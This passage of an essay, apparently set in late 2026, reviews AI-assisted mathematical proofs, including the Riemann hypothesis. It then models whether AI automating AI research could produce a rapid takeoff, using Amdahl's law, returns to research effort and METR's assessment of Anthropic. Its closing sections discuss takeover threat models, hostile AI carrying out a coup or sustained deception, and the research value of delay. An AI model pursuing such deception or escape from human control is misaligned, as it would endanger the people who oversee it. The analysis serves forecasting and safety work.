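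A formal proof can be correct and still prove the wrong thing. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) warns that such a proof may rest on a condition that nothing satisfies. For example, one can prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Alpöge avoided this danger by using the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

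On November 21, the day after he published the proof, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof. They jointly announced that they had "full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct" (Mint, 2026). They used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. They also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

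Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised version, which concerns a larger family of functions. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating as calling the generalised version "vastly more important". On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines that proves both, again with Claude's help. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that Rubinstein's checks of this version found no errors and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favourable results.

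The original was therefore more than 200 times as long as it needed to be. Some outlets reported that a version in ordinary language would take 250,000 pages, but Alpöge apologised on November 23 and said the figure was a joke.

### Correct, but not yet understood

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helped verify the result, said at the time that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was. They have made quick progress since. Rubinstein has a 265-page account that is still incomplete, and others have published accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on the two longer ones, and no human has fully reviewed them.

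On December 2, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT. It concerns a weighted sum over certain primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Holtz proves that if this sum stays below a certain rate of growth, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because even a single zero off the critical line would make the sum exceed that limit. She doesn't prove the hardest part, that the sum does stay below the limit. Readers still have to get that from the Lean proof.

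Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains why AI proofs are hard to follow. A mathematician who has spent months on failed approaches knows which steps matter and which are technical details, and writes the proof accordingly. The Lean code lists every step but doesn't show which ones matter.

Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the proof, requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that as of December no journal had published a complete human-readable proof, and that the institute hadn't decided how to handle a prize whose rules predate modern AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI, released a rival 900-page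 proof on the same day, but it still has gaps.

Whether the proof contains new concepts matters most for the discovery obstacle. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, as saying in March 2026 that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Rubinstein's account makes a new connection look more likely, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought in November that it was too early to say.

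### Other results in mathematics

The Riemann proof is the most famous example, but some lesser-known results are better evidence that a model can come up with the main idea itself.

Paul Erdős conjectured that for *n* points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than *n*. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this, using algebraic number theory to construct arrangements where the number of pairs grows at least as fast as *n*¹⁺ᶜ, for some fixed *c* above zero. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and that many consider its method novel enough for a top journal. Anthropic reported days later that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

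In July, Alpöge announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture says, roughly, that a polynomial map that never squashes space flat must send different points to different places. The counterexample is an explicit formula, so others could check it by direct calculation, and they verified it formally within a day. The two-dimensional case, which experts mostly care about, is still open.

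OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is harder to assess. One of the Clay Institute's problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had found a breakdown in 88 hours and had spent another 17 formalising the proof in Lean. In this proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Nikolaou says the Clay problem allows this kind of answer, whereas Liu says it isn't the unforced Millennium problem and that people also dispute whether the formal statement matches the informal one. According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, humans haven't verified the Navier–Stokes proof with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

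Credit is also disputed. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results with Alpöge hours earlier, following a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. People have since argued about whether one project built on the other. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of breakdown without outside force, also written with a lot of help from AI. As of Liu's notes that month, nobody had independently checked the proof, and its numerical part hadn't been released.

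In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. Liu groups them into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems the model attempted. About half were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Nikolaou says about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OSVerify, an AI checker that Liu helped develop, found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts in one comparison, although he doesn't say in the summary how serious they were.

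The best-known manuscript proves that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, which is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Keating says that it combines many ideas people had "toyed with". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he has condensed its argument to half a page. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) already improves on the result. Mathematicians are simplifying and building on the manuscript, as they normally do with useful work, even though much of it combines familiar ideas in a new way.

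*Faster-than-power-law decay of order parameter correlations in the two-dimensional RP² model* (2026) gives the clearest account of an AI working without expert guidance. In it, a physicist without the relevant expertise says he supplied the question but no scientific or mathematical insight. AI proved a new theorem limiting how strongly distant parts of a simplified model of matter can be correlated, then formalised the proof in Lean. He couldn't check the proof himself, and he relied on ChatGPT and Claude to confirm that the formal statement matched the intended one. He also couldn't tell how much the proof differed from one about a similar model in OpenAI's October release.

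These successes come from a much larger number of attempts. In one study of 700 open Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four on its own. In the official run on 68 open Erdős problems from FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, AI solved two. Some results that seemed new were already known. One Erdős problem that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 had appeared in a Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2012.

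### The disputed enzyme

In experimental science, the evidence is much thinner. On September 23, 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that the company was claiming a discovery in biology. But a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

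If the group is right, Claude may have drawn on work that its users had already done. It might still have contributed something, such as noticing what their findings implied. Establishing that would take a record of what the group told Claude and what Claude added, since a proof checker can't show it. RAND predicted disputes of this kind, and more may follow.

### Who did which part

| Result | Who posed the problem | Who supplied the key idea | Could a machine check it? |
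|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős | OpenAI's model | Nine mathematicians checked it |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Mathematicians | Disputed | Yes, but people dispute whether the formal statement is the right one |
| OpenAI's weaker Riemann result | Mathematicians | OpenAI's model, largely by combining familiar ideas | In principle, as for any proof |
| Correlations in a model of matter | A physicist | AI, perhaps adapting an earlier AI proof | Yes |
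| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude | Yes |
| Enzyme system | A Copenhagen group says it was already studying it | Disputed | No, it requires laboratory work |

These results refute the strongest form of the discovery obstacle, because models have produced important new mathematics despite the way developers train them. Even if models only combine existing ideas, most mathematicians do the same, and the combination in the unit-distance result was novel enough to impress experts.

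Zahavy's claim that language models can't make a jump like Einstein's is harder to defend than before, but it hasn't been refuted. Mathematicians distinguish between solving problems and building theories, which means developing new concepts that explain why things are true. Negative numbers are a simple example, since without them nobody can subtract three from two. It's still unclear whether AI has built a theory in this sense. The Riemann proof may turn out to contain one, which would leave very little of Zahavy's argument.

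People also posed nearly all the problems. Claude's August result is a partial exception, since people asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis and it made progress on a neighbouring question instead. Mathematicians often do this, and some participants in the 2025 discussion predicted that models would learn to pose smaller questions because it helps with big ones. But this independence is modest, because Claude started from a problem Riemann had posed, and there were already 167 years of evidence that the answer would be worth having.

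The results provide the least evidence about the weakness described in the previous section, that AI agents misjudge how much to revise their conclusions after an experiment. When Lean rejects a step, the step hasn't been proved, and an agent doesn't have to weigh that against anything else. By contrast, a failed chemistry experiment might mean that the hypothesis is wrong, the sample was contaminated, or the temperature was wrong.

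A model can also be useful despite being unreliable if its answers are easy to check. If it solves one problem in eleven and a computer picks out the correct answers, the other ten attempts waste only computing time. Laboratories have no such quick check, and each wrong idea may waste months of work. So AI could be excellent at mathematics and still be poor at choosing which drug to test next. *Understanding AI* raises a broader version of this possibility, in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

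Better software around a model can sometimes also help. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry, even with an expert guiding it. The same model found one in 20 hours without human help when it ran inside Pharos, a system that organises agents like a research group. Liu selected his own examples, so they don't show how often this works. But they do show that testing a model on its own can underestimate what it can do with better organisation.

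### How long earlier limits lasted

Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* recalls that when the Clay Institute announced its prizes in 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes said the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". His claim held for 26 years, but more recent claims about AI's limits have tended to fail much sooner.

Some of these were forecasts. In 2022, for example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching Olympiad gold by 2025. Others were low scores on tests designed to be hard for AI. When FrontierMath's most difficult tier, which contains research-level problems, was launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected it and cut it from 50 problems to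 43 between the two scores, but that can't account for most of the increase.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% that September on the foundation's standard set-up. Astra scored 99.9% with extra features that OpenAI designed to manage its memory, but that result can't be compared fairly with scores from the standard set-up.

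| Apparent limit | When | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Clay problems are inaccessible to computers | 2000 | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | 26 years |
| AI is very unlikely to reach Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | It did in July 2025 | About 3 years |
| Language models have had no important new insight | Early 2025 | An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 | Just over a year |
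| The best model scores 5% on FrontierMath's hardest tier | July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 months |
| The best model scores 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026 | About 6 months |

Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis did badly too. Some forecasters had expected it to remain unsolved until 2035, and in October 2026 Tao suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Clay problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That last forecast wasn't necessarily a mistake, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but almost all of these errors were in the same direction.

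Some predicted limits on AI have held up so far, although people remember the predictions that failed spectacularly. Participants in the 2025 discussion thought that asking the right question was harder for AI than answering it, and nearly two years later people still ask most of the questions. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), for example, AI agents found the constructions and proofs and wrote the first drafts, while the human author chose the questions and the direction of the research. RAND's search for a clear conceptual discovery by AI in experimental science has produced no undisputed example after 18 months. Agents that use Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, still often give the expected answer even after researchers have removed the evidence for it.

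Two years isn't long, and Connes would have looked right for a quarter of a century. But the limits AI has overcome were mostly on tasks with a score or a proof checker, whereas those that have lasted involve things like the quality of a question or the depth of a concept, which there is no agreed way to score. Developers can train a model to improve a score, so measurable limits may really fall sooner. It's also harder to notice when AI has overcome a limit that nobody can measure, so some of the remaining limits may be less durable than they look.

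Researchers have only recently become able to measure AI agents' habit of ignoring evidence, and developers can now train against it. If the habit is just as bad in a year or two, that will be much better evidence of a lasting obstacle to discovery than anything available today.

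## Whether a takeoff needs discovery

Even if AI stays weak at discovery, it could do the rest of AI research much faster while people keep coming up with the ideas. How much this would speed up progress depends on how much of the research stays at human speed and how quickly improvements get harder to find.

### How AI would speed up its own development

Suppose a laboratory's computers can run a million AI researchers, and one of the researchers finds a way to run the same model on half the computing power. Once the laboratory installs the change, the same computers can run two million researchers, who look for the next improvement. If they find another one as good, the laboratory will have four million, without having hired a person or bought a chip.

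Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think this loop could squeeze years of AI progress into months or less. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It focuses on software because a company can use a better program almost immediately, while a better chip takes years to bring into production.

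They estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times larger or smaller. They get this number by dividing the roughly 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) OpenAI can generate a day by the 500,000 or so that models each produced when working on research tasks for up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that AI has become as good at research as an expert, that it costs no more to run than it does now, and that OpenAI leaves no computing power for its customers. Still, the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers today.

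Chan and colleagues argue that the numbers would matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That seems right, but it doesn't show that having ten times as many would speed progress up as dramatically. Sacking nine in ten of a company's researchers would leave many of its computers idle, whereas if it had ten times as many researchers, they would have to wait their turn for the same computers.

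### What AI researchers do all day

Take a researcher who wonders whether a language model would learn more from the same text if it read the easy passages first.

| Stage | What happens | Does it need discovery-type reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | She suspects that the order of the text matters | Yes |
| Choice of experiment | She decides to train two small models on the same text, one of them in random order | Yes, because a badly chosen test can't refute the idea |
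| Coding | She writes programs to sort the text and train the models | Rarely |
| Run | The computers train the models | No |
| Interpretation | The model that read the easy passages first does no better, so she has to decide whether the idea is wrong, the sorting was bad or the models were too small | Yes |

Three of the five stages involve discovery, but they don't necessarily take three-fifths of the time. A researcher might have the idea in a few minutes and then spend two weeks on the code.

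AI already does most of the coding at the leading companies, and it is moving into the other stages of research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own count, in which the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People may keep interpreting results for longer, since AI agents were especially bad at it when tested.

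### If a fifth of the work stays slow

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people have to do 20 days' worth of it themselves. AI does the remaining 80 days' work a hundred times faster, in 0.8 days. The project now takes 20.8 days, so research goes 4.8 times as fast. In general, if a share *s* of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs *k* times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

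Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share people do (*s*) | How much faster AI does the rest (*k*) | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 times | 2.0 |
| 20% | 100 times | 4.8 |
| 20% | 1,000 times | 5.0 |
| 20%, but AI helps people do it twice as fast | 100 times | 9.3 |
| 2% | 100 times | 34 |

If people do a fifth of the work at their old speed, making the AI ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 4.8 times to 5.0 times. Helping people do their fifth twice as fast nearly doubles it. An AI that is poor at discovery but good at finding relevant papers, or at noticing that a test can't refute the idea being tested, may therefore matter more than an AI that programs faster.

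However fast the AI is, the total speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*. The discovery obstacle is the claim that *s* won't soon fall below some floor. The level of that floor matters a lot, because a laboratory makes a year's progress in about eleven weeks at a speed-up of 4.8 and in about eleven days at a speed-up of 34.

If people's share of the work stayed fixed, that would also stop the acceleration from reinforcing itself. If the laboratory in the example found an improvement that doubled the speed-up of the AI's part from 100 to 200 times, research as a whole would get only 2% faster. The laboratory would reach nearly five times its old pace and then stay roughly there. To keep accelerating, it would have to give the AI more of the fifth that people still do. If people's share fell to a tenth, research would run 9.2 times as fast as it originally did, even with the AI's part still sped up only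 100 times.

Training models is slow, as is the work people do. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, and even an AI that was brilliant at discovery would have to wait for them. It could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding ways to train with less computing power. Nobody knows how much either would help.

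### Many experiments instead of one good idea

The calculation treats people's share of the work as fixed, but a company can reorganise the work to replace insight with trial and error. Suppose an expert has to try five ideas to find one that works, while an AI with poor judgement has to try a hundred. If each of the AI's trials costs a twentieth as much, it finds improvements as cheaply as the expert does.

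The history of AI gives this some support. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold each year, and attributes this mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. A hundred changes that each improve efficiency by 1% together improve it by a factor of 2.7. An agent can find a 1% improvement without Einstein's imagination, and its poor judgement does less harm if it can measure the result quickly.

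Breakthroughs still matter, and small trials can miss them. The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models, brings large gains when companies train with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when they train with little. A million agents running small trials might have rejected it. Larger trials would have shown its value, but the agents would have needed many more computers to run them.

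Chan and colleagues call the evidence about computing power mixed. The limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but it might if researchers can learn what they need from small models. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might help them make better predictions.

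Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that falls between these possibilities. It comes from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and it makes software progress proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

With the same computers, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much, about 12.6 times as fast. Each addition of labour helps, but by less than the last, and there is no ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law. The formula counts all labour together, so we can't use it to work out whether a lot of competent coding makes up for a shortage of good ideas.

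A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says that they and their colleagues can now test more product ideas than before, but find good ones about as often as they used to. This is one anecdote about products, not AI research, but it is what one would expect if good ideas were scarcer than code.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. They offer this as a reason automated research might accelerate faster than they estimate, since gains in ability would be worth more than equal gains in numbers. But if the number of AIs grows while their scientific judgement stays poor, the same point is a reason to expect less acceleration.

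### Whether improvements get harder to find

Chip design, farming and drug development have needed more and more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate. If AI research goes the same way, a growing workforce of AI researchers might still not accelerate progress.

The key number is the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. Each time efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many researchers. Progress speeds up if this workforce grows faster than the amount of work needed for the next doubling.

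| *r* | Work needed for the next doubling | Size of the workforce | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | Twice as large | Twice as long |
| 1 | Twice as much | Twice as large | The same |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | Twice as large | 0.7 times as long |

So progress slows down if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1.

Chan and colleagues take their values from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. To turn these into a speed, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation,

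d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and *r* is λ/β. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β).

The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly how long training efficiency now takes to double, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The first nine doublings take about 17 months in total, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today.

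The input λ, set at 1.40, looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers often duplicate one another's work. If *r* stays the same but λ is 1, so that doubling the researchers only doubles the pace, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months. An *r* above 1 means that progress accelerates, but the acceleration could still be fairly gentle.

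The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers. Computing power was also growing rapidly throughout the period, so some progress attributed to better ideas may have come from bigger computers, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low.

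*r* cannot stay above 1 for ever. If the doubling times kept shrinking by the same proportion, the equation would give infinite progress after about 19 months, which Chan and colleagues say physical limits rule out. Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up and then meets obstacles, but they don't know when AI would meet them.

Besides diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues list limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time. Human-written text on the internet, for example, is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. But AI can generate its own training data wherever a computer can quickly check the results. Much of AI research can be checked this way, which is one reason to think companies could automate it early.

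All these calculations assume that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, doubling the quality of the software less than doubles research labour. If it multiplies labour by 2^ε, where ε is below 1, progress accelerates only if ε is greater than 1/*r*, which is 0.83 if *r* is 1.2 and 0.53 if *r* is 1.9. In the earlier example, where people did a fifth of the work, doubling the AI's speed made research only 2% faster, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.03, far below both thresholds.

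The fixed fifth is an extreme case, because better AI would also take over some of what people do. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others showing that explosive growth is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. But the sceptics and their opponents disagree about which tasks will remain hard to automate, and nobody has good data on this.

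In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and others set a similar test: the loop can sustain itself only if AI can keep accelerating AI progress even when the number of people and the amount of computing power stop growing. Drawing on this work, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution to research productivity hadn't yet reached the necessary level, but newer systems were probably getting close. Until AI reaches that level, a company that stopped adding staff and computers would eventually stop accelerating.

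### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence of how much AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and headcount, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 staff interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

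METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have been improving on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

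METR is confident that Anthropic didn't achieve this acceleration by scaling up its training runs faster than before. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. In passages that Zvi quotes, METR also says it saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this either, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

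The acceleration came mainly from people using AI as an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR understood that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This limitation is compatible with AI completing a quarter of the company's research work under light supervision, because much of that work may be routine.

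In May, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. That criticism now looks well founded. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

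### How far to trust the doubling

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company says it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That motive is reasonable because Anthropic is worried about a race, but it is also convenient because the company is about to sell shares. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like.

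Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at everything else. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

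Zvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The case for sustained acceleration relies on newer models that the public can't use.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. But even if the answer were accurate, it wouldn't mean that the company was moving 12 times as fast. If AI makes people 12 times faster at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, they finish the whole job only about twice as fast.

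It is also hard to say how much of the doubling AI caused. Tadepalli argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double the pace on its own, but only by 2 if computing power for research also doubled. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

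Tadepalli's distinction matters for forecasting takeoff because an AI can copy a better program in seconds, but somebody has to pay for more computers and build them. One could still argue that AI deserves some of the credit for the extra computers, since Anthropic would have bought them because of AI.

People can also speed up progress by finding a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. So faster progress alone isn't evidence that AI is improving itself.

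Despite these doubts, some real acceleration from AI seems likely. Benchmarks, interviews and surveys all suggest it, and METR's team hadn't expected to find much. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

### Acceleration without independent discovery

If METR is right, a company can make AI progress about twice as fast even while its AI can't do the most important research alone. So AI's inability to discover things on its own doesn't mean it won't speed up AI research. But a doubling doesn't show that a takeoff has begun. By Amdahl's law, progress would double if AI did half the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old speed.

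People who expect the speed-up to level off at about threefold and people who expect it to reach thirtyfold could both have predicted a doubling by now. They disagree about whether AI will take over choosing questions and interpreting results, and benchmarks with answers a computer can check provide little evidence about that.

METR has begun to test this more directly. In late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new evaluations that include more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

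Designing a useful test of AI is part of AI research, so the failure is good evidence that people still have work to do in that field. It is less clear how long this will last. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Judging ideas is easier than coming up with them, but it is part of choosing experiments.

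Other forecasters extrapolate from Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, projects that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work AI already does. Companies have probably automated the easy parts first, so the trend may slow even if the hard parts aren't impossible for AI.

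A lasting weakness at discovery would therefore make the fastest takeoffs less likely, but it would not keep progress at its present speed. Suppose that going from human-level AI to AI far beyond it would take ten years of research without AI's help. At twice that pace, it would take five years. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, and AI did the rest a hundred times faster, it would take about two years. If people's share fell to 2%, it would take less than four months. Even the slower figures assume that nobody finds a much better method for existing computers.

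## Would a lasting obstacle remove the danger or postpone it?

Suppose AI's weakness at discovery is real and more scale never repairs it. Language models would get cheaper and faster, but people would still have to choose the questions and judge the results. AI far beyond human level would have to wait until somebody found a different method. An optimist can say that the wait would make people much safer, and a pessimist can say that it would only put off the same danger. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, is gloomier than either. He agrees with the sceptics that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he thinks their replacement could leap ahead of an unprepared world. ("Foom" is slang for such a leap.)

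### What more time would buy

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, raises the possibility that large language models (LLMs) can't reason in new situations. Models at the time struggled to plan how to rearrange coloured blocks, and they did far worse when researchers disguised the problem with unfamiliar words. If they couldn't reason in new situations, and neither scale nor better tools could fix this, dangerous AI was at least one major breakthrough away, because AIs that can't make simple plans are unlikely to carry out a coup.

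The obstacle might both slow down research and stop a hostile AI from carrying out a long plan. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, a post from early 2025, develops this idea by dividing thinking into generating thoughts and assessing them. It argues that language models have no specialised part for assessment. Hard research and sustained deception both need many steps, each depending on the last, so an uncaught mistake can ruin everything after it.

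The post's test case is a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. Four adjacent cards each have two neighbours whose numbers match, and the other three each have neighbours whose numbers differ. One solution is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed and got it wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out its reasoning but still usually failed. By early 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could check its conclusions, backtrack and find an answer. The post's author estimated that such models could manage about four steps in a row, but admits making up that figure. The author thought AGI would need to match what a smart person can work out in ten years, and estimated that it was more than ten years away, "maybe 15".

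The post gives no p(doom). It says the US administration of 2029 to 2033 will probably matter more than the current one, and that attitudes to safety may change before AGI arrives. But in a reply to a reader, the author says steady progress could end in doom even if it took 15 years, and that 15 years feels short.

The later superintelligence arrives, the lower p(doom) is for any fixed date. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, whenever it comes. If she gives it a 70% chance of arriving within ten years, her p(doom) for the decade is 14%. If she then learns that language models can't get there and cuts the 70% to 20%, her p(doom) for the decade falls to 4%. That 20% chance of arrival is roughly what someone replying under *Foom & Doom 1* gives for AGI within a decade if current progress fizzles. But if she is sure that superintelligence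 will arrive eventually, her p(doom) with no end date stays at 20% unless people use the extra years to make it safer.

Governments could use those years to write laws and find out which ones work, and developers could study lying and cheating in systems too weak to take over. People would also stay involved in the research, where they could notice if something looked wrong. According to the 2025 post, it is plausible that teams of people and models will outperform either alone for a long time. A commenter on *broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the worlds where powerful AI arrives soon are the riskier ones. If that is right, a delay would help even if powerful AI is certain to come.

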